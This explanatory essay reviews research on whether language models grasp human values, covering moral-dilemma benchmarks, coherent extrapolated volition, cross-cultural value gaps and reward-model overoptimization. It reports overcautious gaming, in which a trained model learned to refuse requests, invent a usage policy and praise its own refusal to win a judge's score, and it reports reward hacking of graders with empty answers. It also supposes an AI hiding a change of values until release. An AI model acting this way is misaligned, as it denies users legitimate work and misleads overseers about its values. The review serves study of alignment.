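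The 70 percent figure is hard to interpret because no philosopher wrote an analysis for the same checker to score. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, made a fairer comparison by having models write checklists, as the philosophers had. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89 percent of the weighted content of the philosophers' lists, GPT-5.4's 88 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84 percent. The same three models' analyses had covered only 68 to 72 percent. An analysis normally develops some considerations and leaves others out, so the lower scores don't show that the models were unaware of what they omitted.

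Zhu and Lazar also looked for points that only the models or only the philosophers raised. The models raised more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers, even in 100 dilemmas chosen because the philosophers had contributed the most points of their own. Nearly half of the models' unique points concerned things like balanced framing or practical next steps, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not count as moral considerations. The philosophers more often raised general duties and effects on careers and institutions.

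The result is good evidence that leading models can identify which considerations matter, but the test may not be very demanding. Lists from Mistral 7B, a small model, covered 86 percent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Yet a version of Mistral 7B changed its answer in 78 percent of the self-driving car dilemmas when the order of the descriptions was swapped. Evidently a model can list good reasons without being able to use them to decide.

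The checklists caused part of the low score on the original benchmark. Many items demanded several things at once or favored one line of argument, contrary to the instructions given to the philosophers. After GPT-5.4 rewrote 44 percent of the items to make them more general and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score rose from 71 to 89 percent. But broader items are easier to satisfy, and even a model with only 4 billion parameters scored 89 percent on the revised checklists. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method doesn't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given before it, or whether those reasons produced the verdict.

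Lazar concludes that reasoning about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". "Solvable" seems fair, but calling it solved would require evidence that models weigh the considerations sensibly as well as list them. The results on paraphrases suggest that models often don't weigh them sensibly when a case is close.

### People as the standard

Barnett's standard was ordinary human judgment, so critics of the fragility thesis can point out that people fail many of these tests too. The order and wording of moral questions affect people's answers, and Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether they affect models' answers more. Most of the rewording studies tested only models, so they can't show that models do worse than people.

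The studies that did include people had mixed results. Models match or beat people at discussing a clearly written case, and they cover most of the points philosophers consider worth mentioning. But they are less stable. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found larger biases in models than in people, and the study of altered acts found that models responded less than people to changes in meaning. Oh and Demberg also cite a 2024 study of survey questions in which typing errors and scrambled letters shifted models' answers, though such changes are known to have little effect on people. Models also did far worse than people on EgoNormia, a 2025 test of social norms in first-person video. Lazar considers many of its multiple-choice questions ambiguous, though people did better on the same questions.

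Even if models were at least as consistent as people, their inconsistency might do more harm, because every copy of a model makes the same error. A person who gives too much weight to whatever comes first will make some bad decisions, but other people will err in different ways. Lazar adds that people are rarely coherent either, but institutions and other people hold them to account. He sees no reason to limit our ambitions for AI to the human level.

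Developers can also reduce errors by asking a model the same question in many wordings and both orders, then averaging the answers, which is impractical with people. In the earlier calculation, a model that slightly favored option A chose it 77 percent of the time in one format and 31 percent in the other. The average is 54 percent, which reflects the slight preference for A. But averaging only cancels errors that differ from one wording to the next. It would not remove a general bias toward inaction or correct a model that treats an altered act as the familiar one.

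Barnett could reasonably reply that he never required competence. A function that reliably gives good answers is useful however it reaches them, just as a thermometer is useful without understanding heat. But a thermometer's makers know why it works and at what temperatures it will fail. Nobody knows as much about why a language model gives good verdicts or when it will stop giving them, so evidence of competence is the main reason to trust its verdicts in cases unlike those already tested.

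The evidence up to 2026 gives only limited support for that trust. Leading models no longer seem to lose track of the relevant facts in a cluttered description, as several did in early 2025. Choosing an option purely by its label appeared mainly in small, older models, and the evidence of an exaggerated bias toward inaction and "no" also comes from models of 2025 or earlier. But models from 2026 are still sensitive to order and paraphrase, at least in close cases.

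Lazar's ladder results suggest that the remaining problem may be worse on unfamiliar subjects. Models were more coherent on subjects close to those that developers cover when they train models to behave well. GLM 4.5 Base, which had pretraining but not this later training, met the requirement in only 10 percent of cases. Lazar suspects that the later training gives a model a stable character only near the situations it covers, and that further away the model falls back on the jumble of human attitudes it picked up from text. His group has not yet tested this.

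## Whether ordinary moral opinion is the right target

Even if a model's verdicts were perfectly stable and always agreed with most people's, it would be unclear whether the model had learned human values, because people in this debate use "human values" in two ways. Barnett means roughly what ordinary people say when asked. Yudkowsky and Soares often mean idealized values, the ones people would hold after learning more and reflecting for a long time. A commenter on Barnett's essay thought that much of the disagreement there came from this difference, and wrote that anyone can get the first kind of values by asking GPT-4 or a random person.

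The confusion extends beyond one forum. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. The papers rely heavily on "preferences" instead, which can reduce a value to a choice between two options.

### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known account of idealized values is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B. Fred has decided on A, but in a clear sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. We find it by working out what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

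CEV extends this to everyone. It is what humanity would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Knowing more covers the diamond case, and thinking faster covers plans and arguments that people would reach with more time. Being more the people we wished we were covers cases like Fred's decision to murder Steve. Fred justifies the decision by saying that Steve hurts others, but in fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. His volition therefore excludes the murder. Growing up further together is included because people shape one another's views.

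The word "coherent" means that the machine acts only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree. A strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of humanity might block a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. In the example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the machine prevents people from being turned into paperclips because nearly everybody would object, but it leaves pizza toppings alone because people would still disagree about them.

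Yudkowsky also distinguishes volitions by their distance from a person's present views. The person would accept a short-distance volition as soon as someone explained it. They would accept a medium-distance one only after years of education and argument, and a long-distance one would baffle them. If our remote future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, though it might stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

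Present opinion may be badly wrong, which is the case for aiming at idealized values instead. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence, perhaps to maximize glorious deaths in battle. They could have done better by asking for what they would want after learning new facts and hearing more arguments, and we may be in the same position. But nobody has turned coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) into something a computer could calculate, and Arbital describes even "know more" as a complicated and value-laden idea. The commenter who distinguished the two meanings was not sure that the idealized kind had a coherent definition.

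### How one model can pass the first test and not have taken the second

Suppose people would reverse ten of their verdicts on a hundred moral questions if they reflected long enough. A model that matches present opinion on every question scores 100 when graded against present opinion and 90 when graded against the verdicts people would reach on reflection. A model that has correctly worked out all ten reversals gets the opposite scores. Researchers can grade only against present opinion, so they would prefer the first model and count the second model's ten correct answers as mistakes. These figures are invented. Reflection might change one verdict or forty, and researchers can't find out how many from the benchmarks.

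This doesn't show that models have learned nothing about idealized values. Human text contains the arguments of reformers as well as the opinions they were attacking, and models are trained on far more of both than any one person has read. But there is no agreed account of which arguments are right. The same commenter thought that working out idealized values would take new moral concepts and arguments, and that producing them was about as hard as original science and far beyond GPT-4. Models have become much more inventive since then, but there is still no agreed way to test a new moral idea as an experiment can test a scientific theory.

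As a test, Soares suggested that developers train a model only on text from before 1991 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like CEV. He admitted that this would test the relevant ability only indirectly, since people invent such schemes mostly because they notice how hard it is to name a good goal outright.

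Barnett asked Soares whether, if ordinary humans can't pick out something worth optimizing for, he believed that nobody can or that only extraordinary humans can. Barnett thought it a little silly to say that ordinary humans couldn't do it even by deliberating in groups. Soares replied that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by specifying a process instead of its result. This partly supports Barnett's position, because any such process has to start from what people are like now. A good model of ordinary opinion would help with that first step, though small errors in it might grow in later steps.

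### How much ethics it takes to avoid a catastrophe

The critics answer that the standard has risen since the debate began. If the Outcome Pump gets the mother out of the burning building by throwing her into the air, she dies, and nobody needs a century of reflection to see that this is bad. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett treats CEV as something to aspire to if every part of alignment were solved, not as the minimum needed to prevent extinction. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he is asking for something like "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1", not for perfect goals or satisfactory answers to dilemmas that divide reasonable people. Yudkowsky doesn't think present techniques will meet even that lower standard.

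The quotation settles the question of standards in Barnett's favor, at least where the aim is survival, since any recent model will say that disassembling everyone is wrong. It settles little else, because Yudkowsky's complaint was that nobody can make a powerful AI act on even a requirement that modest.

Arbital's entry on CEV also supports the critics on what to aim for first. It describes CEV as far too difficult a target for anyone's first attempt at a smarter-than-human machine, which should instead carry out some limited task. Barnett pointed to a related entry about such machines. An AI told to cure cancer needs to know that dead patients and ruined hospitals don't count as success, but it doesn't need a complete theory of the good. Ordinary moral judgment, which models have, seems close to adequate for such a task.

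Value fragility, however, is a claim about optimizing the whole future, and here its defenders have a better case. A machine with that much power would face choices on which most people have no opinion or a confused one. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that humans have not imagined most of the borderline cases the future could contain and would need real moral argument to decide them, so no collection of labeled examples could fix the boundaries of "good". Another commenter on Barnett's essay worried more specifically that a powerful AI might be able to make the scenario in an exotic thought experiment real, when the result would be enormously valuable on one answer to the experiment and nearly worthless on the other.

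For example, a machine might be able to run a trillion contented digital minds on the energy that supports a city. Most people have no settled view on whether that would be a good use of the energy. A model could learn to predict their survey answers, but those answers would be guesses. A machine with limited aims could postpone the question, but one that maximizes a score over all possible futures has to assign a score to this future too.

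Yudkowsky would rather avoid both kinds of human values in a first powerful AI. Besides corrigibility, he mentions "low impact", which means changing little beyond what the task requires, and "soft optimization", which means searching less hard for the best result. He doubts that human text teaches these any more than it teaches corrigibility. A commenter replied that people do write about such things, and that developers could use a model's grasp of the concepts to define goals, at least to a first approximation.

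A test of everyday moral judgment does not test corrigibility, though the commenter is right that the relevant concepts are there. People have written a great deal about obedience, caution and leaving well enough alone, and one can understand a monastic rule without living by it. But the text has many more examples of people praising kindness than of anyone accepting shutdown, so a model's idea of corrigibility may be less exact. That might matter less if a corrigible AI tolerates more error, as Carlsmith thinks. How well such concepts would hold up as a system kept learning and met new situations was, for the commenter, an important open question.

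### Whose opinions the models have learned

The critics' standard is also less definite than it sounds, because ordinary opinion is divided. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Instead of keeping only the majority's answer, they kept the individual judgments, 51,776 in all, or an average of 32 per dilemma. They had a model reword each story and discarded the 93 percent that it still recognized as coming from the forum. They then asked each of ten models about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and measured the gap

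Δ = | share of people answering "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that were "acceptable" |

Where at least 90 percent of people agreed, the models' answers came close to theirs. Where people divided almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for a panel of all ten. In an evenly split case, a model that always gave the same verdict would be off by 0.5, while one that reproduced the split perfectly would still be off by about 0.07 by chance, with 32 answers. The models were well over halfway from reproducing the split to always giving the same verdict, and their verdict was usually that the writer had done nothing wrong.

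Asking a model the same question 32 times is more like asking one person 32 times than asking 32 people, and a person who answers consistently may still know that others disagree. But a machine that acted on the model's consistent answers would side with one half of humanity in nearly every case where people are closely divided.

People and models also gave different reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that both mentioned into 60 groups. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2 percent. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. How often someone mentions a value is a poor guide to how much weight they give it. Even so, Grace's argument depends on the errors in learned values being small and spread out, and the models hardly mentioned many of the less common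 values.

The researchers reduced the gap by telling the models which values to consider, sampled from those that people raise on the same topic. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8. In the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5, which is smaller than the gap that chance alone should produce, so the exact size of the improvement is doubtful. The models could evidently represent a wider range of people when instructed to, but the information about that range came from the people themselves. All the human judgments came from users of one website who chose to judge strangers.

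Opinion also divides between countries, and early models leaned toward American values. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson et al., 2026) reports tests of a 2021 version of GPT-3 that had little or no training in how to behave. When asked to summarize Australia's firearms policy, the model presented it as a threat to liberty. It turned a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice, and Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal into a case for controlling immigration. It kept closer to the values in United Nations documents, perhaps because many countries had already negotiated the wording. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of five somewhat later GPT models, all of which had values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

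Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) studied more recent models in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. They used ten questions from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in many countries for decades, to place 40 countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with security to a concern with self-expression, which includes tolerance and equality. They asked four models to estimate how a population would divide among the possible answers, so the estimates could reflect disagreement within that population.

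When the question mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's true position. The average country is only 0.40 units from the center of the map, so guessing the center every time would have been more accurate. The models' default answers evidently don't represent the average person. Their answers were much closer when the question named the country.

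| Model | Distance from the latest survey, country named | Years behind the latest survey | Share of real change captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.15 | 4.5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | 6.0 | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.24 | 4.7 | 68% |

The last column covers the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction. Three of the four models still placed countries too far toward self-expression, and four of the five countries they placed worst were in East and Southeast Asia. The models also did badly with the six countries that had changed direction sharply during the period. Six countries and four models gave 24 cases, and in four of them the model reproduced both the turn and a reasonable part of the movement.

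The results on change are the closest evidence here about idealized values, but they are still indirect, because countries change their values through wealth, war and fashion as well as reflection. Still, if a model captures only about half of a change that surveys have already recorded, there is little reason to trust its forecast of where centuries of moral argument would lead.

How a model is prompted also affects how closely its answers match people's. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the same survey to four models and scored the distance between each answer and those of real respondents on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers in English were 0.34 away. Telling it that the user came from the respondents' country barely reduced the distance. Asking it to answer as a person from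 that country reduced it to 0.31, and asking it to predict what such a person would say reduced it to 0.27. Prediction also worked best for Gemini and Qwen, while for Claude prediction and role-play worked equally well. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, since a single answer can't match a divided population.

So these models contain more information about other people's values than their default answers show. Developers can use that information, but the gap complicates Barnett's instruction to ask a language model what is good. A developer who asks for the model's own view gets different values from one who asks what Jordanians think. Even with that information, someone has to choose whose values to ask about and how to combine the answers.

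### Arguments that could change a machine's values

People sometimes revise their values because of an argument, and a capable AI might do the same. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine a family of arguments that could have this effect. They imagine a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave them a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but the person no longer has any justification for it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. According to the argument, selection shaped our values by favoring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce and had no tendency to track moral truth, so we have no justification for those values.

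Some versions are aimed at a particular value, such as the wish for retribution or the habit of putting our own species first, and others at the whole of morality. Dale and Saad stress that all of this is extremely controversial. Some philosophers object that the same reasoning would undermine too many of our other beliefs, but an argument can change someone's mind even if it is unsound.

These arguments widen the gap between the two meanings of human values. Most people have never come across them, so the arguments have had little effect on present opinion. CEV is what people would want after considering all the arguments, including these. If the arguments are good, our idealized values may lack some things that nearly everyone now cares about, and a model could predict present opinion perfectly without revealing this.

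A well-behaved AI that wasn't exposed to debunking arguments in training may also meet them after release and revise its values then. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing the arguments from the training text, because the premises appear throughout the text and a clever system could reassemble them. Training the AI to accept every such argument would quickly ruin it, and training it to accept only the good ones might teach the wrong lesson. An AI that learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice came from tribal instincts might go on to reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason. An AI might also hide a change of mind until after its release, like a child in a strict religious home who puts off exploring her doubts until she has left.

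Dale and Saad report no experiments, and the danger depends on an AI acting on its conclusions in moral philosophy, which it may not do. People often don't act on theirs. For example, philosophers who accept that evolution explains parental love still love their children. An AI's conclusions might affect it just as little, or it might take them more seriously than we take ours.

They advise that an AI should err towards changing its values too little rather than too much, because a wrong response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous AI safe. They propose an "AI parliament" of members with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all members agree. As a trial, they suggest giving three copies of GPT-4 the views of a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers would show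 the copies fabricated evidence that evolution explains why we think early death is bad, then have them vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget, which a single vote against would prevent if unanimity is required.

The scheme works only if its members make different mistakes. Strimling and colleagues found that even models from different companies tended to misjudge the same social norms, and three copies of one model with different instructions probably share even more of their mistakes. Dale and Saad accept that the scheme is also unsuitable where doing nothing is dangerous, as in highway driving.

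A cautious parliament would also protect present opinion from good arguments. A parliament of ancient Greeks might have kept voting for glorious deaths in battle. Dale and Saad therefore want human overseers to be able to correct the members later. Yudkowsky had a similar safeguard in mind in 2004. If a young AI found people's extrapolated wishes too chaotic to work out, it was supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, instead of guessing.

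## Whether a model's moral judgment can serve as a goal to be optimized

Even if ordinary moral opinion is a good enough target and a language model knows it well, someone still has to turn that knowledge into a goal. The most direct way, which a participant in one forum thread proposed, is to have the model score every outcome a machine could bring about and have the machine pursue the outcome with the highest score. But as with image classifiers, the model's accuracy on typical cases is a poor guide to the result.

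Suppose the model judges 999 of every 1,000 plans correctly and gives the other one full marks regardless of merit, and that only one plan in 100,000 deserves full marks. Among 100,000 plans, about a hundred will get full marks by mistake and one will earn them. Although the model is 99.9 percent accurate, a machine that picks a plan with full marks will pick an undeserving one about 99 percent of the time. Better outcomes are rarer, so the mistakes outnumber them by more. The small scorer from the ETHICS tests that preferred everyone's death to a car accident would be a terrible goal to optimize.

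### The best of n

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the damage grows with the amount of search. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. A language model then wrote n responses to each request, and they recorded the gold score of the response that the proxy scored highest.

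They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which describes how far the selected responses differ from what the language model would have written anyway. It is the average of ln(P/Q) over the selected responses, where P is a response's probability after selection and Q its probability before. For the best of n responses it equals ln n − (n−1)/n. If d is the square root of that number, the gold score follows

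R = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how fast the proxy's errors catch up. The scale starts from zero, the average score of an unselected response.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when n is about 148. It then declines gradually while the proxy score keeps rising, and the best of 10,000 responses has a gold score of 0.81, slightly less than the best of ten. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000 and then used it to successfully predict results up to n = 60,000. If it also held far beyond that range, the best of 24 million responses would be no better than one picked at random.

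Normally distributed noise in the proxy would have slowed the gold score's rise without reversing it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the search moving away from the kind of response they had trained the proxy on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after answers have become too long.

Larger proxies had a smaller β and led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Beyond that, more data helped. Using a larger language model to write the responses did not make over-optimization worse, which slightly supports the critics.

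However, more data helps only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, doubling the gain achievable with a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. Their theory assumes that the quality of each response is an independent draw, so learning about one response reveals nothing about the others. That assumption is pessimistic, but the formula also closely fitted their real proxies, which were pretrained language models that already contained a good deal of information about good answers.

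### Judges that accept a blank space

Developers now often have a general-purpose language model grade each response, which is closer to what Barnett had in mind. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a weakness in this method when a training run went wrong. The model they were training had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the correct answers but still kept marking these openings as right.

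Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty answers on a range of judges. GPT-4o accepted a single blank space as correct for 36 percent of grade-school math problems. Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers 67 percent of the time on average, though it agreed with human graders on ordinary answers almost as well as GPT-4o.

A larger judge was not reliably safer. The 7-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted only 13 percent of the empty answers. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote of five attempts reduced the large model's rate to 51 percent but raised the small model's to 40 percent. Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty openings, marked as wrong, to a judge's training data, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted about one empty answer in a thousand. The additions included none of the ten test answers.

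Newer judges have fewer of these flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven judges on fourteen kinds of empty or evasive answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge released in 2026, accepted essentially only one kind. They also found a way to predict which flaw a model will exploit first, by multiplying how often the model tries a trick by how often the judge accepts it. A trick that works 90 percent of the time but appears in 1 percent of answers is rewarded 0.9 times per hundred answers. One that works half the time but appears in 4 percent is rewarded twice, so training reinforces it sooner. The trick with the highest product came first in all 12 main runs where a model exploited its judge, while the trick that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six.

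A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether a model would exploit it. Of two closely related judges, one was 98 percent accurate and the other 93 percent. On hard problems, models exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one.

Exploitation never occurred on easy problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so a trick that succeeds where honest attempts fail is strongly reinforced. Really good futures are presumably hard to find too, so a machine searching for them might also end up exploiting its judge. But Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the models first. The original model produced them in only 19 of nearly 175,000 answers, and models without planted tricks did not exploit their judge in 300 steps of training.

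### Grading without a right answer

Questions about medicine or ethics usually have no single correct answer to compare with, so developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to check. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Training a model to raise this score can reinforce whatever the biases favor.

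Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the results. Of the medical criteria that the weak judge newly credited, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15 and 21 percent, so a better judge helped a lot here.

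However, a judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward bad answers. When the three checkers compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained under the strong judge to the original model on 86 percent of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78 percent. Training had made the answers more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain. Listing everything an answer should avoid is much harder, as the Outcome Pump example illustrates.

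This result supports Barnett's preference for asking a model over writing out a standard, since the checkers detected the decline when they could judge the whole answer. But Mahmoud and colleagues had not trained any model to win those overall comparisons. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its overall quality scores from 0 to 9. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

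Judges that scored immediately produced the familiar pattern, in which the training score rose while the gold score fell. With judges that reasoned first, the gold score rose too, which would count as success by the standards of Gao's experiment. But when Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the trained model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, also rated these responses highly. On a creative writing test that GPT-4.1 judged, a small Llama model using this strategy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time.

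Anyone who had asked for a story would have seen the problem at once. The case shows a weakness in experiments that use one model to represent the truth, because an error shared by the gold judge and its imitators isn't counted as an error. It is also uncomfortably similar to the moral case, since the trick that worked was a display of scruples.

### Optimizing for moral reasoning

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* is the nearest thing to an experiment on moral verdicts. In it, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on moral dilemmas and scored the answers with the philosophers' checklists from Chiu et al. GPT-5 was too expensive to grade every attempt, so they trained a judge with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate its grades. The judge agreed with GPT-5 on 87 percent of the general dilemmas and 69 percent of those that required reasoning within a particular moral theory.

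On a scale from −1 to 1, the most effective training method raised one model's score on the general dilemmas from 0.37 to 0.67 and the other's from 0.44 to 0.69. Zhang and colleagues also found that high-scoring answers to moral dilemmas resembled one another more than high-scoring solutions to math problems did. They conclude that training for moral reasoning doesn't need special methods to preserve variety.

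Both results could come from better moral reasoning or from the model learning a style that the small judge scores highly. A rubric score can't distinguish the two, and the medical experiment gives some reason to suspect the second. The checklists also measure what a response discusses, not whether the outcome it recommends is good.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the proposal. Such a test would have a language model rate the moral value of outcomes, search hard for the outcome with the highest rating, and ask people who hadn't seen the ratings to evaluate it. Researchers could do this with written descriptions of outcomes at little cost. Even a good result would leave open whether the descriptions had omitted something important, since the search could favor outcomes that merely sound good.

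### Stopping early

The obvious remedy is to optimize less. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, stopping at the best of 148 gives the full benefit and none of the decline. In practice nobody can see the gold score, so developers need another sign of when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found one by comparing how probable the model's answers were with and without the rubric provided. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of when the checkers' scores did. The weak judge's score was still rising near the end of training, so developers could not have used it to tell when to stop.

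In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical argument for mild optimization. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, even a goal containing very little information about what people want can lead to better results than an uninformed policy if the machine pursues it gently enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

For a machine that optimizes a fixed goal as hard as possible, they prove that safety requires much more information. In their simplest case, a share s of all outcomes is good, and each outcome has a chance p of being attainable. If the machine is to reach a good outcome with probability v, its goal must contain at least

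(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about what people want. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable and has to rank good ones highly in every situation that might arise.

How alarming this is depends on how large the minimum is. If one outcome in a hundred is good, each is attainable with a chance of one in a million, and v is 0.9, the minimum is about 5.5 million bits, or less than a megabyte. Language models are thousands of times larger. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that the real requirement could be millions or billions of terabytes, because describing even one safe outcome might take terabytes. They also assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, or that a machine can generalize only within groups of similar outcomes. The theorem therefore assumes much of what is in dispute,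 since critics of the fragility thesis think human values have patterns that a model can learn and apply to new cases.

### When a penalty for straying fails

Developers usually penalize a model for drifting from the original model, in proportion to the KL divergence between the two. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether such a penalty can work depends on how common extreme errors are.

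Errors are heavy-tailed if very large ones are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose the chance that an ordinary response has an error above x is 1/x². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A model that produces them once in a hundred responses raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. Errors above a million occur once in a trillion responses. A model that produces those once in 10,000 responses raises its average score by at least 100, with a KL divergence of only about 0.002. By producing rarer and larger errors, a model can raise its average score by any amount with almost no KL penalty. It still behaves normally nearly all the time, and its responses are on average no better than before.

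The same strategy fails when errors follow a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. If their standard deviation is 1, producing an error of 1,000 once in a hundred responses would add 10 to the average score and about 5,000 to the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes true value rise without limit too.

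In tests of two open reward models, the scores looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text found only strings so improbable that using one of them in 1 percent of responses would raise the KL divergence by about 13 and the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those reward models, but the favorable theorem requires errors to be independent of true value, and theirs probably were not. The unfavorable theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but not that training would find them.

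A judge that can only answer from 0 to 9 cannot make unlimited errors, so a bounded scale prevents this failure, but it didn't prevent the invented usage policies. The scale is also awkward for rating whole futures, because one future might contain a billion times as many happy lives as another and both could get a 9. A judge whose scores reflected such differences could easily have heavy-tailed errors.

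### Retraining the judge

Developers can also collect new judgments as the model changes and train a new judge on them. For reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model toward higher scores, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows d(α − β ln d), where d is the distance the model has moved. They calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, would add βd ln k. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, four rounds would raise the gold score from 4.2 to 7.7. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that every new proxy is as good as the first and that the distances add up.

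Other methods change the standard without requiring a new judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes removing a random subset of a rubric's criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to exploit any one of them. Removing 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training.

All of these remedies depend on someone recognizing a bad result, which is much harder with a plan to remake part of the world than with a blank space or an invented policy. Gao and colleagues deliberately left out the gap between what raters choose and what people want. They also warned that their curves may not hold for models that can manipulate the proxy.

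One participant in the forum thread described the problem as a race between how many steps ahead a machine can plan and how hard developers have made it to find an input that fools the judge. The same advances in AI will probably improve both judges and planners, so it isn't obvious which will stay ahead. Developers can at least help the judge by using it only to check plans, not to train the planner. A planner that has never been rewarded for fooling the judge should stumble on a flaw much less often, just as the original model in Lyu and colleagues' study hardly ever wrote an empty answer.

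## Whether models act on the values they can state

Most language models now not only judge outcomes but also advise people, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. If knowing human values is different from pursuing them, as the defenders argue, a model's actions should sometimes conflict with the values it states. Researchers have looked for such cases.

### Ordinary conversations

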